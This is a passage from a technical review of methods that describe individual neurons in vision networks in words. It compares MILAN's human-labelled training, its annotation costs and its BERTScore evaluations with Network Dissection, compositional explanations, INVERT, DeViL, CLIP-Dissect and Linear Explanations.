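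Good descriptions may also cost more than $0.08. *Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks with Language Models* (2024) compared the output of several methods with the human descriptions in MILANNOTATIONS. Describing every neuron as "depictions" scored better than any of the methods. The paper suggests that noise and disagreement between annotators caused this result, and rejects the dataset as a standard for comparing methods. The measure of text similarity may also be partly responsible, since it evidently rewards vague words. But if the labels are a problem, improving them would take better-paid annotators or more time per neuron.

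Careful study design can sometimes reduce the human work needed. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) reports cutting the estimated cost of a large crowd study from $108,000 to $720, though the study asked people to rate finished descriptions, not write them.

### When annotators must be specialists

Few people can recognise a mass with a spiculated edge in a mammogram, so labelling units in medical networks can require experts. In *Expert identification of visual primitives used by CNNs during mammogram classification* (Wu, Peck and colleagues, 2018), two breast radiologists and a medical physicist, all among the paper's authors, labelled 134 units from four networks trained to detect breast cancer. The networks had far too many units for three people to label them all. Each survey listed 40 to 50 units, and for each unit the experts could look at more image patches and at the whole mammogram.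 The survey saved their answers after every unit so that they could spread the work over several sessions and avoid fatigue.

In *DeepMiner*, Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2018) studied a ResNet-152 that classified mammogram patches as normal, benign or malignant. They considered it infeasible to label all 2,048 units in the last convolutional layer, so a radiologist and a medical physicist labelled 60 of them, about 3%. In 45 of the 60, at least one of the two experts found a medical phenomenon they could name.

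Neither mammogram study gives hours or pay. At the Llama expert's pace, describing all 2,048 units works out to about 123 hours for one person, or three weeks of full-time work. That is possible, but a lot to ask of a radiologist for one layer of one network, and the work would have to be repeated for the next network.

The 60 units covered a larger share of the network's behaviour than 3%. The researchers defined a unit's influence on a decision as its highest activation on the image multiplied by its weight for the chosen class. For each of the three classes, they picked the 20 units that were most often influential, then looked at the eight most influential units for each test image. The 20 units picked for the normal class filled 59% of these top-eight places, those for the benign class 70%, and those for the malignant class 76%.

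With so few labels available, this is a sensible way to choose neurons if the aim is to explain a classifier's decisions. It is less suitable for finding unexpected neurons, because it would seldom select one that matters only in rare cases. Sixty labels are also far too few to train an explainer like MILAN from scratch.

The cost of annotation has also limited research on linguistic concepts. *Discovering Latent Concepts Learned in BERT* (2022) grouped words that the language model BERT represents in similar ways and asked three annotators whether the groups were meaningful. The annotators read the sentences in which the words occurred and also judged whether two related groups formed a meaningful larger one. Because annotation was expensive, the researchers restricted it to 279 of the 1,000 groups in BERT's final layer. An extra step resolved disagreements among the annotators. To speed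 up later rounds, the researchers gave them a growing list of the labels already in use.

Machines may not help much in specialist fields either. *LINE* (2026) uses a language model and an image generator to find descriptions, and it works only if both models can represent the concepts involved. According to the paper, good enough models may not exist for fields such as medical and satellite imaging. Cheap machine descriptions are therefore likely to be least reliable in some of the fields where human descriptions are hardest to get.

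### When a trained explainer pays for itself

Training an explainer has a fixed cost, $F$, which consists of the human labels for the sample and the training itself. After that, describing a neuron costs $c_e$, the price of running the explainer, instead of $c_h$, the price of having people describe it. For $N$ new neurons, the explainer is cheaper if

$$F + N c_e < N c_h, \quad\text{that is, if}\quad N > \frac{F}{c_h - c_e}$$

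Here the $N$ neurons don't include the labelled sample. If the sample comes from the same network and people would have described those neurons anyway, the labels add no expense, and the savings on the remaining neurons only have to cover the cost of training.

As a worked case, take MILAN's 20,272 labelled neurons at $0.24 each, or $4,865. Suppose that training costs $500 and that running the explainer costs $0.01 per neuron. Both of these figures are assumptions. The break-even point is then

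$$N = \frac{4{,}865 + 500}{0.24 - 0.01} \approx 23{,}300$$

The vision transformer with 24,576 neurons is only just past this point. Describing it with the explainer would cost about $5,600 in total, compared with $5,900 for labelling it directly. Most of the saving comes from reusing the explainer. For ten such networks, the explainer would cost $7,800 and direct labelling $59,000.

The break-even point depends heavily on how many descriptions each neuron gets and whether researcher time is counted. Someone who just wants the neurons described might settle for one description each instead of three. Direct labelling then costs $0.08 per neuron, and the break-even point rises from 23,300 neurons to about 76,600. With three descriptions each, including 80 hours of a researcher's time at $50 an hour to build the explainer raises the break-even point from 23,300 neurons to about 40,700.

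When the explainer costs little to train and run, the break-even point stays close to the number of neurons in the labelled sample, whatever annotators earn, because higher wages raise the cost of the training labels as well as the cost of direct labelling. An explainer that needed only 2,000 labelled neurons would therefore break even after about a tenth as many neurons. With radiologists as annotators, it would also save much more money on each further neuron.

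In the formula, a description from the explainer is worth as much as one from a human. If only half of the explainer's descriptions are usable, each usable one costs twice as much, and people must do extra work to identify the usable half.

Machine pipelines are now cheaper than human annotators, so an explainer trained on human labels should be compared with them on cost. If their 2024 price of $0.023 per description replaces $c_h$ and the other figures stay the same, the explainer would break even only after about 412,000 descriptions (arithmetic). That price is for text, so the comparison with MILAN is rough. At the 2026 price of about $0.001, an explainer that costs $0.01 per description to run would never break even. Where general-purpose models can describe neurons adequately, the case for collecting human training labels depends on whether those labels lead to better descriptions.

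## How well the trained explainer works beyond the neurons people labelled

Training an explainer saves work only if it can describe neurons that nobody has labelled. To test this, Hernandez and colleagues left the human descriptions of some neurons out of MILAN's training, had MILAN describe those neurons, and compared its descriptions with the annotators'. MILAN's descriptions matched the annotators' better than those of older methods did, but they usually matched less well on unfamiliar kinds of network than on familiar ones. The annotators' descriptions resembled one another even less than they resembled MILAN's, so the similarity scores are hard to interpret.

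### How BERTScore compares two descriptions

A language model turns each word of the two texts into a vector, a list of numbers that reflects the word's meaning in its context. Let $x_i$ be the vectors for the human description and $\hat{x}_j$ those for the explainer's, all scaled to length 1. BERTScore matches each word with its closest counterpart in the other text:

$$R = \frac{1}{|x|}\sum_i \max_j\, x_i^\top \hat{x}_j, \qquad P = \frac{1}{|\hat{x}|}\sum_j \max_i\, x_i^\top \hat{x}_j, \qquad F = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

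$R$ is high if everything the person wrote has a close match in the explainer's text, and $P$ is high if everything the explainer wrote has a close match in the person's. Papers usually report $F$, which combines the two.

Even unrelated English phrases get a high raw score, so researchers often rescale the scores so that random pairs of texts land near 0 and identical texts at 1. Hernandez and colleagues don't state whether they did this, but some of their scores are as low as 0.01, which would be very unusual without rescaling.

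### Held-out neurons and held-out networks

In the easiest test, MILAN trained on 90% of a network's labelled neurons and described the other 10%. In a harder test, it trained on labelled neurons from other networks and described neurons in a network left out of training. The last column gives inter-annotator agreement, the average BERTScore between different people's descriptions of the same neuron.

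| Network | 10% of neurons held out | Whole network held out | Agreement between annotators |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, ImageNet | 0.39 | 0.38 | 0.25 |
| AlexNet, Places365 | 0.47 | 0.37 | 0.27 |
| ResNet152, ImageNet | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.21 |
| ResNet152, Places365 | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.17 |
| BigGAN, ImageNet | 0.49 | – | 0.26 |
| BigGAN, Places365 | 0.52 | – | 0.24 |
| DINO, ImageNet | – | 0.34 | 0.23 |

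For the ImageNet AlexNet, an explainer trained on about 1,040 labelled neurons from that network scored almost the same as one trained on about 19,100 from other networks. Labelling those 1,040 neurons would have cost about $250 at MILAN's rates. Training on the network's own labels helped much more for the Places365 AlexNet, but the explainer scored slightly better without them for the Places365 ResNet152. These comparisons are rough because the 10% test sets for the two AlexNets contain only 115 and 137 neurons.

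Every held-out classifier still had close relatives in the training data, such as the same design trained on the other image collection. Hernandez and colleagues therefore also withheld whole groups of networks:

| Trained on | Tested on | Neurons tested | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | ResNet152 | 7,808 | 0.28 |
| ResNet152 | AlexNet | 2,528 | 0.35 |
| Networks trained on ImageNet | Networks trained on Places365 | 10,272 | 0.30 |
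| Networks trained on Places365 | Networks trained on ImageNet | 8,800 | 0.33 |
| Classifiers | BigGAN | 8,736 | 0.34 |
| BigGAN | Classifiers | 10,336 | 0.27 |

The drop in score is clearest for BigGAN. MILAN scored 0.49 and 0.52 on BigGAN neurons after training on other neurons from the same network, but only 0.34 after training on neurons from classifiers. MILAN did better on the transformer DINO than DINO's unfamiliar design might suggest, because the design affects MILAN only through the image regions that activate the neurons.

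All of these tests use everyday photographs or generated images that imitate them. MILAN processes images with a classifier trained on ImageNet, so even the hardest test uses images fairly similar to those the classifier was trained on. We can therefore tell little from the scores about how well MILAN would work on mammograms or satellite images. Hernandez and colleagues warn that the captioner may behave unexpectedly far outside its training domain, and Kopf and colleagues list MILAN's dependence on one labelled dataset as a limitation.

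### Comparison with older methods

For four held-out networks, Hernandez and colleagues also scored two methods that choose labels from lists of concepts:

| Held-out network | Compositional Explanations | Network Dissection | MILAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, ImageNet | 0.01 | 0.24 | 0.38 |
| AlexNet, Places365 | 0.02 | 0.21 | 0.37 |
| ResNet152, ImageNet | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.35 |
| ResNet152, Places365 | 0.03 | 0.22 | 0.31 |

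MILAN has an advantage here unrelated to accuracy, because it was trained on descriptions from the same group of annotators who supplied the reference descriptions. Compositional Explanations produces formulas that join up to three concepts, such as "grass AND NOT water". No annotator would write that way, so a formula could fit a neuron well and still score close to zero. Hernandez and colleagues attribute the method's low scores to its small vocabulary and complicated formulas. They also ran Network Dissection without its texture labels, which might have suited many early-layer neurons.

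The MILAN paper describes these experiments mainly as a sanity check of the trained models, not as direct evidence that MILAN is useful or reliable for interpretability. According to the paper, a better test is whether people can use the descriptions to learn something about a network and act on it.

### Why people agree with each other so little

Some of the disagreement is only about wording. For example, three annotators described one AlexNet neuron as "the legs of animals", "legs of birds and animals" and "upper portion of animal legs". For another neuron, they wrote "whiskers of animals and flowers", "items with many thin lines in a row" and "lines radiating out from a common nucleus". These three descriptions differ in generality, and the last two also describe different arrangements of lines.

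Other human descriptions are poor. *MAMI* (Fauzulhaq, Parwitayasa and colleagues, 2024) includes a rambling human description of pictures that "tell different appealing stories". Two trained explainers described the same neuron as responding to pink objects. If they were right, scoring them against the human description would have penalised them for it.

People can agree much more closely in free text when the task is narrower. For *TxSum* (2025), annotators described transfers on Ethereum, a blockchain network, under set headings such as intent and result. The average rescaled BERTScore between pairs of annotators was 0.91 to 0.98. The vocabulary for describing these transfers is small and fairly standard, whereas MILAN's annotators had to find the common theme of 15 image regions and decide how specific to be.

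### How a model can match people better than they match each other

On every network, MILAN's descriptions agree with human annotations more closely than the annotators agree with each other. This does not mean that MILAN describes neurons better than people do, because a model trained on many people's descriptions tends to produce a typical phrase without any one person's peculiarities.

A simplified calculation shows how much this can help. Suppose that each description is a vector $m + e$, where $m$ is what all annotators share and $e$ is one person's deviation, unrelated to $m$ and to anyone else's deviation. If all deviations have the same length, the cosine similarity between two people is

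$$\rho = \frac{\|m\|^2}{\|m\|^2 + \|e\|^2}$$

A model that produced exactly $m$ would have a similarity of $\sqrt{\rho}$ with each person. If people agree with each other at $\rho = 0.25$, the model scores 0.50, so a model's score can be higher than the agreement between people. This doesn't give an exact upper limit for MILAN, because BERTScore compares words rather than whole descriptions.

The scoring procedure may also have favoured MILAN. Each neuron has three human descriptions, and Hernandez and colleagues don't explain how they combined the comparisons. The standard BERTScore software keeps the best match when given several references. If they used it this way, MILAN's description had three chances to match a human one, while a comparison between two annotators offers only one.

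Vague descriptions also benefit when annotators write very different things, because a general word may be moderately similar to all of them. This may be why "depictions" did so well as a description of every neuron.

### Why a high score does not make a description true

BERTScore measures how closely the explainer's description matches the annotators' description, without using the neuron's activations. If the annotators had mistakenly written "grass" for the neuron that fires on grass near animals, an explainer that also wrote "grass" would get a perfect score.

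BERTScore can also miss differences in meaning. MILAN described one neuron as "diagonal lines" when a person had written "horizontal lines". These phrases probably score high because they share a word and their other words are closely related, but a neuron that detects one kind of line may not respond to the other. For another neuron, MILAN's description was "number pads" and the person's was "areas that look like keys on a keyboard". These agree much better in meaning but share hardly any words.

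The output neurons of a classifier allow a better check because each one stands for a known class, whose name is the correct description. On ResNet-50's output neurons, *Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks with Language Models* reports a BERTScore of 0.82 for MILAN and 0.83 for a newer method, apparently without rescaling. Scores from a model designed to compare whole sentences were much further apart, at 0.28 for MILAN and 0.46 for the newer method. Two methods can therefore have similar BERTScores even when one gives descriptions much closer to the correct ones.

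### What the failures look like

Hernandez and colleagues show three failures on unfamiliar neurons. In one, MILAN described an AlexNet neuron that responded to several things, including brass instruments, as "noodle dishes", apparently because it matched the curved, yellowish shapes to something in its training data. In another, MILAN described a BigGAN neuron as "similar color patterns" where a person had written "sea life". MILAN's description may be true, but it would fit many other neurons.

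For a DINO neuron, the annotator wrote "the crowd" but MILAN produced "athletes", which describes what was near the highlighted region instead of what was in it. MILAN uses information from outside the mask, which can help it with grass near animals but may have caused the error here.

After training only on classifiers, MILAN used just 202 different words to describe all 8,736 BigGAN neurons. The annotators used 1,147 for the 1,536 neurons in one stage of one BigGAN network. About a quarter of MILAN's words for BigGAN were adjectives, roughly three times the annotators' share (calculated from the figures for each layer).

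### Do the labels or the architecture set the limit?

MILAN's captioner is an old design whose only language training came from the 60,000 descriptions. An explainer built on a pretrained language model might do better with the same labels. Dani, Rio-Torto and colleagues (2023) tested this in *DeViL* with two such explainers, ClipCap and their own model, also called DeViL. Both learn to turn image features into a prompt for the language model. DeViL normally trains on ordinary captions, but for this comparison they trained it on MILANNOTATIONS.

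Over the same 13 tests, the average BERTScore was 0.362 for MILAN, 0.381 for ClipCap and 0.382 for DeViL. DeViL scored 0.384 when it used the same type of image classifier as MILAN, so its small advantage over MILAN doesn't depend on a better image model. DeViL's newer design did not transfer better, as its average fell by 0.11 between the within-network tests and the harder ones, compared with 0.10 for MILAN (calculated).

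Dani and colleagues acknowledge that the margins are small, but argue that small differences in BERTScore can still rank methods reliably. The retraining experiments in *MAMI* give reason to doubt this. Fauzulhaq and colleagues retrained MILAN's design on the Places365 networks with a different batch size and learning rate, and with their own split into training and test data because the original was not public. AlexNet scored 0.40 instead of the published 0.47, a difference more than three times DeViL's average gain. The team also tried three other attention mechanisms, and all four versions scored between 0.47 and 0.48 on the three networks combined.

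These models are very different but have similar scores, so the labels, and the way BERTScore uses them, probably limit the score more than the architecture does. Better architectures may still improve the descriptions without changing the score much. For what appears to be the crowd neuron, DeViL wrote "people and stadiums", which is closer to the annotator's answer than "athletes". DeViL also clearly beat ClipCap on other measures of caption quality, although Dani and colleagues have no MILAN scores on those measures. Careful new labels for a few hundred held-out neurons would help settle the question, but neither study collected any.

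### Does the explainer describe the network or only the images?

Sammani and Deligiannis argue that trained explainers in general aren't faithful to the models they explain, because they learn what people would like to hear and amount to image captioning. They add that these explainers readily learn shortcuts, which are statistical patterns that produce good scores without real understanding. Their source for this is their own earlier paper, *Uni-NLX* (Sammani and Deligiannis, 2023), which trained one model to explain predictions in seven tasks involving images and text. Their objection concerns explanations of single predictions, but it could also apply to neuron descriptions.

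MILAN is a captioner, and the target network influences its descriptions only through the exemplars. But a person who describes a neuron from its exemplars has the same information, so this part of the objection applies to any description based on exemplars, whether a person or a trained model writes it. A separate risk is that a captioner learns shortcuts. For instance, it might learn that stadium pictures usually go with descriptions of athletes, and then give too little weight to the highlighted region.

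The best evidence that MILAN's descriptions are connected with a network's behaviour comes from experiments that deleted neurons. Hernandez and colleagues had MILAN describe the neurons of a ResNet18 that was not in its training data. They ranked the neurons by properties of the descriptions, such as the number of adjectives, and deleted them in that order, 2% at a time. Compared with random deletion, accuracy fell faster when they started with neurons whose descriptions had many adjectives or prepositions, and more slowly when they started with neurons whose descriptions combined very different things, such as dog faces and cupcakes. If the descriptions had no connection with the network's behaviour, deleting neurons in these orders should have reduced accuracy about as much as deleting them at random.

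However, a neuron's layer could explain part of this result. Neurons whose descriptions contain many adjectives are most common in the early layers, and those whose descriptions contain very dissimilar words are more common in the late ones. Deleting early neurons may do more damage regardless of their descriptions. The random deletions did not control for layer, but shuffling the descriptions within each layer would test this explanation.

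A comparison of networks trained with and without blurred faces avoids this problem. MILAN found 213 face neurons in the networks trained on ordinary ImageNet photographs, but only 142 in networks of the same designs trained with the faces blurred. In both cases the exemplars were unblurred and the explainer was the same, so the difference must come from the networks. Removing text neurons made a classifier harder to mislead, which also supports the reply.

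One further demonstration is weaker than it looks. MILAN described a neuron as responding to both animals and vehicles, and the researchers pasted a military vehicle into an unrelated photograph. The network then classified the picture as "amphibian", which they took to mean an animal. But that ImageNet class contains amphibious vehicles, so the network may have recognised the vehicle.

These experiments indicate that MILAN's descriptions contain some information about the network. But the experiments mostly concern groups of neurons, and a group can behave as expected even if many of its descriptions are wrong. Checking a single description requires showing the neuron new images and measuring its response.

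### Signs that an explainer has left its training range

None of these studies measured how reliably the following signs identify a wrong description, but they are worth checking before using an explainer on a new network:

- The explainer uses a few phrases for a large share of the neurons, or far fewer different words than people use for similar ones.
- Many descriptions would fit almost any picture. For one neuron that three other methods associated with darkness or black, MILAN's description was "nothing".
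- The text repeats itself, as in "roofs and roofs", or breaks off in the middle of a phrase.
- A description fits the photographs but not the highlighted regions. If moving the highlights to another part of the images doesn't change the text, the explainer is probably describing the context.
- A specific object in the description is missing from most of the exemplars. Finding this out still requires someone to look at a sample of them.
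- The exemplars are unlike any images in the training data, for example scans or drawings when the annotators saw only photographs.

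## Using labels that people made for other purposes

MILAN learned from descriptions of neurons that people wrote. Several other methods need no such descriptions because they reuse labels that people made for other purposes: outlines of objects, class names, captions, and text that accompanies pictures on the web. They differ in how detailed the labels must be and how hard it is to add a concept that the labels lack.

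### Concepts outlined in images

Network Dissection needs the most detailed labels. Bau and colleagues assembled a collection for it called Broden, which has labels for 584 kinds of object, 468 scenes, 234 object parts, 47 textures, 32 materials and 11 colours. Scene and texture labels apply to whole images instead of outlined regions, and a program assigned the colour labels.

The method scores each neuron as if it were trying to outline each concept:

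1. Run all the images through the target model and record the neuron's grid of activations for each one.
2. Find the threshold that the neuron exceeds at only 0.5% of positions across the whole collection.
3. Enlarge each grid to the size of its image and keep the region above the threshold.
4. Compare this region with the region marked for each concept.

The comparison uses a ratio called intersection over union (IoU):

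$$\text{IoU}_{k,c} = \frac{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cap L_c(x)|}{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cup L_c(x)|}$$

Here $M_k(x)$ is the region of image $x$ where neuron $k$ fires, $L_c(x)$ is the region marked as concept $c$, and the bars denote the number of pixels. The IoU is 1 if the regions always coincide and 0 if they never overlap. The neuron's label is the concept with the highest IoU, but Bau and colleagues count the neuron as a detector only if that IoU is above 0.04.

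Take the grass neuron again, with invented numbers. Suppose the collection has a million pixels, so the neuron's region covers 5,000 of them.

| Concept | Pixels marked | Pixels in both regions | Pixels in either region | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| grass | 50,000 | 4,500 | 50,500 | 0.09 |
| cow | 6,000 | 300 | 10,700 | 0.03 |
| grass AND pasture | 7,000 | 3,500 | 8,500 | 0.41 |

Among single concepts, "grass" scores highest and passes the cut-off. Its score is still low because the neuron does not activate on 91% of the marked grass. This is evidence that the label is too broad, but a reader who sees only the word "grass" would miss it.

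The fixed threshold also makes large concepts harder to match. A neuron that fires on 0.5% of the pixels can't reach an IoU of 0.04 for any concept that covers more than about 12.5% of them, even if every pixel it fires on belongs to the concept (calculated). Sky or walls could exceed this limit.

A unit with a low IoU can still be a good detector. The airplane unit in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* had an IoU of only 9.0%, but a simple threshold on its activation separated ImageNet's two airplane classes from all the others with 85.6% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing.

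That later version of Network Dissection marks 1,825 concepts with a segmentation model and uses a threshold of 1% instead of 0.5%. Since the segmentation model can mark any picture, the researchers could also study a generator of kitchen scenes, whose output nobody had labelled. In one layer of the generator, they found 19 units that matched objects and 41 that matched parts of objects.

The labels helped to explain what a scene classifier relied on. The four units whose removal most hurt its recognition of ski resorts had labels for snow, mountains, trees and houses. Removing all four lowered accuracy on that class from 81.4% to 64.0%, where chance is 50%.

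### Logical combinations

The third row of the table shows that a combination of concepts can fit better than any single one. A scene label covers the whole picture, so "grass AND pasture" selects the grass in pictures of pastures. That is much closer to "grass near animals" than "grass" alone, though still not the same. "Grass AND cow" would select almost nothing, because hardly any pixel carries both labels.

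Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, search for such formulas automatically. They start with single concepts, join each of the ten best formulas to every other concept with AND, OR or AND NOT, keep the ten best results, and repeat. They tested this on the 512 neurons in the last convolutional layer of a scene classifier, with 1,105 concepts. The average IoU rose from 0.059 with single concepts to 0.099 with formulas of up to ten concepts.

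Network Dissection labels one neuron "bullring", with an IoU of 0.05. The longer formula lists baseball fields, tennis courts and other sports grounds, excludes football fields, and raises the IoU to 0.17. The single label was misleading because it named one rare case of what the neuron detects.

But someone still has to interpret the formulas. Mu and Andreas inspected 128 neurons by hand and judged that 69% responded to a meaningful combination, while the other 31% were polysemantic. In about a third of the meaningful cases, the words in the formula had no obvious connection. For instance, a person had to notice that the neuron labeled "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape" detects vertical rails, which Broden has no label for.

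The search may also miss the best formula. *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (2025) estimates that trying every combination in Mu and Andreas's setting would take 2.8 × 10¹⁴ operations, and *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* (2025) calls an exhaustive search infeasible in most common settings. The threshold also discards all but the strongest activations, so *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (2023) computes the IoU for a chosen range of activations. A neuron can then have separate formulas for its weak and strong responses.

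For text, suitable labels can take almost no effort to get. Mu and Andreas also studied a model that judges whether one sentence follows from another. They described its neurons using the 2,000 most common words, parts of speech assigned by software, and the share of words the two sentences have in common. One neuron fired mainly when "man" appeared in the first sentence but not in the second, and another when the sentences shared most of their words. These rules are crude, and the model tended to be less accurate when such easily explained neurons were active. Neurons that respond to meaning would be much harder to describe with a list of words.

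### Class labels for whole images

INVERT needs only labels for what each image shows, without outlines of the objects. *Labeling Neural Representations with Inverse Recognition* (Bykov, Kopf and colleagues, 2023) applies it to the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, each labeled with one of 1,000 classes. The paper adds 473 broader categories from WordNet, a database that arranges English words by meaning, so a picture of a garbage truck also counts as a truck and a motor vehicle.

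INVERT reduces the neuron's response to each image to a single number, usually its average activation. It then measures how well this number separates images with a concept from images without it:

$$\text{AUC}(f,c) = \frac{1}{|D_0|\,|D_1|}\sum_{x \in D_0}\sum_{y \in D_1} \mathbf{1}[f(x) < f(y)]$$

$D_1$ is the set of images that show the concept, $D_0$ is the set of images that don't, and the bracket counts 1 if the neuron is more active on $y$ than on $x$. AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the share of pairs in the right order, meaning that the neuron is more active on the image that shows the concept. If a neuron's activations are 9 and 4 on two pictures of cows and 5, 1 and 0 on three pictures without cows, five of the six pairs are in the right order, so the AUC is 0.83. Guessing would give 0.5.

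AUC needs no threshold and works for neurons that produce one number per image, which Network Dissection was not designed for. But it favours narrow concepts. For one neuron in an image classifier, "recreational vehicle OR trailer truck OR garbage truck" had an AUC of 0.96 but covered only 0.3% of the images. When Bykov and colleagues required the concept to cover at least 1%, they got a formula for public transport and motor vehicles other than cars, with an AUC of 0.82. The user therefore has to decide how general a description should be.

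Bykov and colleagues also test whether the neuron's activations differ significantly between images with and without the concept. This test can expose a label that is no better than chance, but the best of 1,473 labels passes it easily. Unless one corrects for the number of labels tried, about 74 labels (5% of 1,473) would pass by luck at the usual 5% level for a neuron unrelated to any concept.

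The correct label is known for a classifier's output neurons. In three ImageNet classifiers, INVERT found it for 73% to 87% of these neurons, and Network Dissection for only 19% to 20%. In two segmentation models, both methods found the correct label for at least 95% of neurons. The correct label was always among the candidates in these tests, but it often isn't for neurons inside the network.

Whole-image labels also don't show which part of the image the neuron responds to. ImageNet has many animal classes but none for grass, so INVERT would probably name the grass neuron after a grazing animal and leave out the grass, whereas Network Dissection would leave out the animals.

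### Captions

Captions can mention combinations of concepts that no list of labels includes. The usual version of DeViL, by Dani and colleagues, learns from 3 million captioned images from the web.

DeViL connects the target vision model to a language model through a small network and trains only that network. The network turns the vision model's activations into ten vectors, which serve as a prompt for the language model. It is trained to make the language model produce the image's caption. Training takes 24 hours on one A100, a data-centre graphics processor, and must be repeated for each new target model.

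Since captions describe whole images, DeViL averages the activations over all positions during training, after randomly dropping some positions and some entire layers. The dropping trains the network between the two models on incomplete input, since users may later give it only one position from one layer. When Dani and colleagues tested the captions on a single layer, CIDEr, a measure of similarity to human captions, was 75.9 with both kinds of dropping and 4.7 with neither.

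DeViL's text depends on both the layer and the target model. For a picture of a school bus, DeViL wrote "bus" for the last layer of a vision transformer, mentioned yellow for the sixth and wrote "square" for the third. For a picture containing the written word "pizza", DeViL linked the word to pizza when given activations from CLIP, which was trained on text as well as images, but not when given activations from an ImageNet classifier. A captioner that did not use the target model's activations could not have shown this difference.

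The captions match human ones less well in earlier layers. For the same transformer, CIDEr falls from 61.6 at layer 9 to 20.2 at layer 3. Part of this drop is expected, because people who caption photographs write about objects such as buses and seldom about shapes such as squares. Their captions therefore also give DeViL few examples of the language it needs for early layers.

Another limitation of DeViL trained on captions, and a more important one here, is that it describes all the activations at one position in one image, not what a single neuron responds to across images. To describe single neurons, Dani and colleagues used the version trained on MILAN's labels. Captions thus replaced the human labels for a related task, but the published tests don't show that they can replace them for describing single neurons. LaViSE, a 2022 method for explaining the filters of convolutional networks,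 also trains on general image datasets.

### Matching neurons with words through CLIP

CLIP-Dissect, which uses CLIP in place of marked images, needs no training. Besides the list of candidate words, the user supplies only a set of unlabelled pictures, called probe images. As Khan and colleagues describe it, the method compares a neuron's activations with the "activations" of each concept:

1. Run the probe images through the target model. This gives a matrix with one row per image and one column per neuron.
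2. Have CLIP turn every probe image and every word into a vector, and compute how similar each image is to each word. This gives a second matrix, with one row per image and one column per word.
3. For each neuron, compare its column with the column of every word, and choose the word with the best match.

In this invented example, the match is the correlation between two columns, which is their cosine similarity after subtracting the averages.

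| Probe image | Neuron's activation | CLIP: "grass" | CLIP: "cow" | CLIP: "pasture" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cows on grass | 9 | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.33 |
| plain lawn | 1 | 0.32 | 0.14 | 0.20 |
| cow in a barn | 2 | 0.15 | 0.33 | 0.22 |
| street | 0 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| **Correlation with the neuron** | | 0.52 | 0.66 | **0.92** |

The plain lawn counts against "grass" and the barn counts against "cow", so the method returns "pasture". If the user had left "pasture" off the list, the method would have returned "cow" with no sign that a better label was missing. Khan and colleagues set a minimum score for accepting a label, but this helps only if the wrong label scores below it.

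In practice, the comparison often uses soft-WPMI, a softer version of the weighted score that MILAN uses to rank its candidates. Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) write in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* that CLIP-Dissect, like most methods, concentrates on the strongest activations. If so, pictures such as the plain lawn would have less influence than in the example.

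Because nobody has to label anything for a new network, users can apply the method repeatedly. Khan and colleagues used it to label the neurons of a scene classifier at several points during its training. After one pass through the data, the neurons they followed had labels for lines and textures, such as "zigzagged", and labels for objects and scenes appeared later. The method didn't need outlined images, but most of these experiments took their word list from Broden and so still relied on the vocabulary of the people who outlined Broden's images.

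CLIP's mistakes also carry over to the neuron labels. DeViL's result for the written word "pizza" indicates that CLIP represents a picture of a word much like a picture of the thing it names, so a neuron that responds to printed text on menus could get the label "pizza". CLIP has also had little chance to learn words for simple patterns, because web captions seldom mention them.

FALCON also relies on CLIP but takes its candidate words from a large collection of captions. It compares these captions with cropped parts of the images that activate a neuron most. Kopf and colleagues say it can be applied only to predetermined neurons and not to every type of vision model. *LINE* attributes poor results to the cropping, since a small crop can be hard to recognise out of context.

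Linear Explanations is designed for neurons that respond to several things. It describes a neuron as a weighted sum of concepts, such as "3 × dog + 2 × cat":

$$a_k(x) \approx \sum_i w_i\, c_i(x)$$

Here $a_k(x)$ is the neuron's activation on image $x$, $c_i(x)$ indicates whether concept $i$ is present, and $w_i$ is the concept's weight. Unlike AND and OR, the weights can express that a neuron responds strongly to dogs and weakly to cats. Oikarinen and colleagues note that the method is meant to predict the whole range of activations, so it also takes into account images that activate the neuron weakly or not at all.

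The values of $c_i(x)$ can come from existing class labels or from SigLIP, which, like CLIP, is a model trained on images and text. SigLIP estimates whether each concept is present. Machine-made labels like these, used in place of human labels, are called pseudo-labels. This saves a lot of money, since Oikarinen and colleagues estimate that having three crowd workers check one concept in all 50,000 ImageNet validation images would cost about $600. The user still has to supply the list of concepts.

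### How the methods compare

Kopf and colleagues test a description by having an image generator draw it. Their score is the AUC with which the neuron separates the generated pictures from ordinary ones. Correct class names for output neurons scored 0.98 or 0.99 in this test, and random names 0.44 to 0.49. The researchers then tested 50 neurons from a late layer of each of six vision models:

| Target model | MILAN | CLIP-Dissect | INVERT |
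|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, ImageNet | 0.61 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| ResNet50, ImageNet | 0.44 | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet | 0.53 | 0.78 | 0.89 |
| DINO ViT-S/8, ImageNet | 0.59 | 0.95 | 0.73 |
| DenseNet161, Places365 | 0.56 | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| ResNet50, Places365 | 0.65 | 0.92 | 0.94 |

MILAN, the only one of the three trained on descriptions of neurons, did little better than chance. The test puts MILAN at a disadvantage because an image generator can't do much with a description like "similar patterns", but that vagueness is also a fault in the description. INVERT has an advantage on AUC because it uses AUC to choose its labels. On a second measure, the difference in average activation, CLIP-Dissect beat INVERT on five of the six models.

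In a separate test on ResNet18, all the methods tended to score lower in earlier layers. CLIP-Dissect and INVERT still had high AUCs there, while FALCON, like MILAN, stayed near 0.5.

Oikarinen and colleagues used a test without generated images. SigLIP acts as the simulator: it estimates how well the description fits each ImageNet validation image, and the score is the correlation between these estimates and the neuron's activations. With one concept per neuron, the results were:

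| Method | ResNet-50, last block | Vision transformer, last MLP layer |
|---|---|---|
| MILAN | 0.09 | 0.02 |
| Network Dissection with a segmentation model | 0.12 | 0.03 |
| INVERT | 0.19 | 0.13 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.19 | 0.18 |
| Linear Explanations with class labels | 0.18 | 0.27 |
| Linear Explanations with SigLIP | 0.24 | 0.30 |

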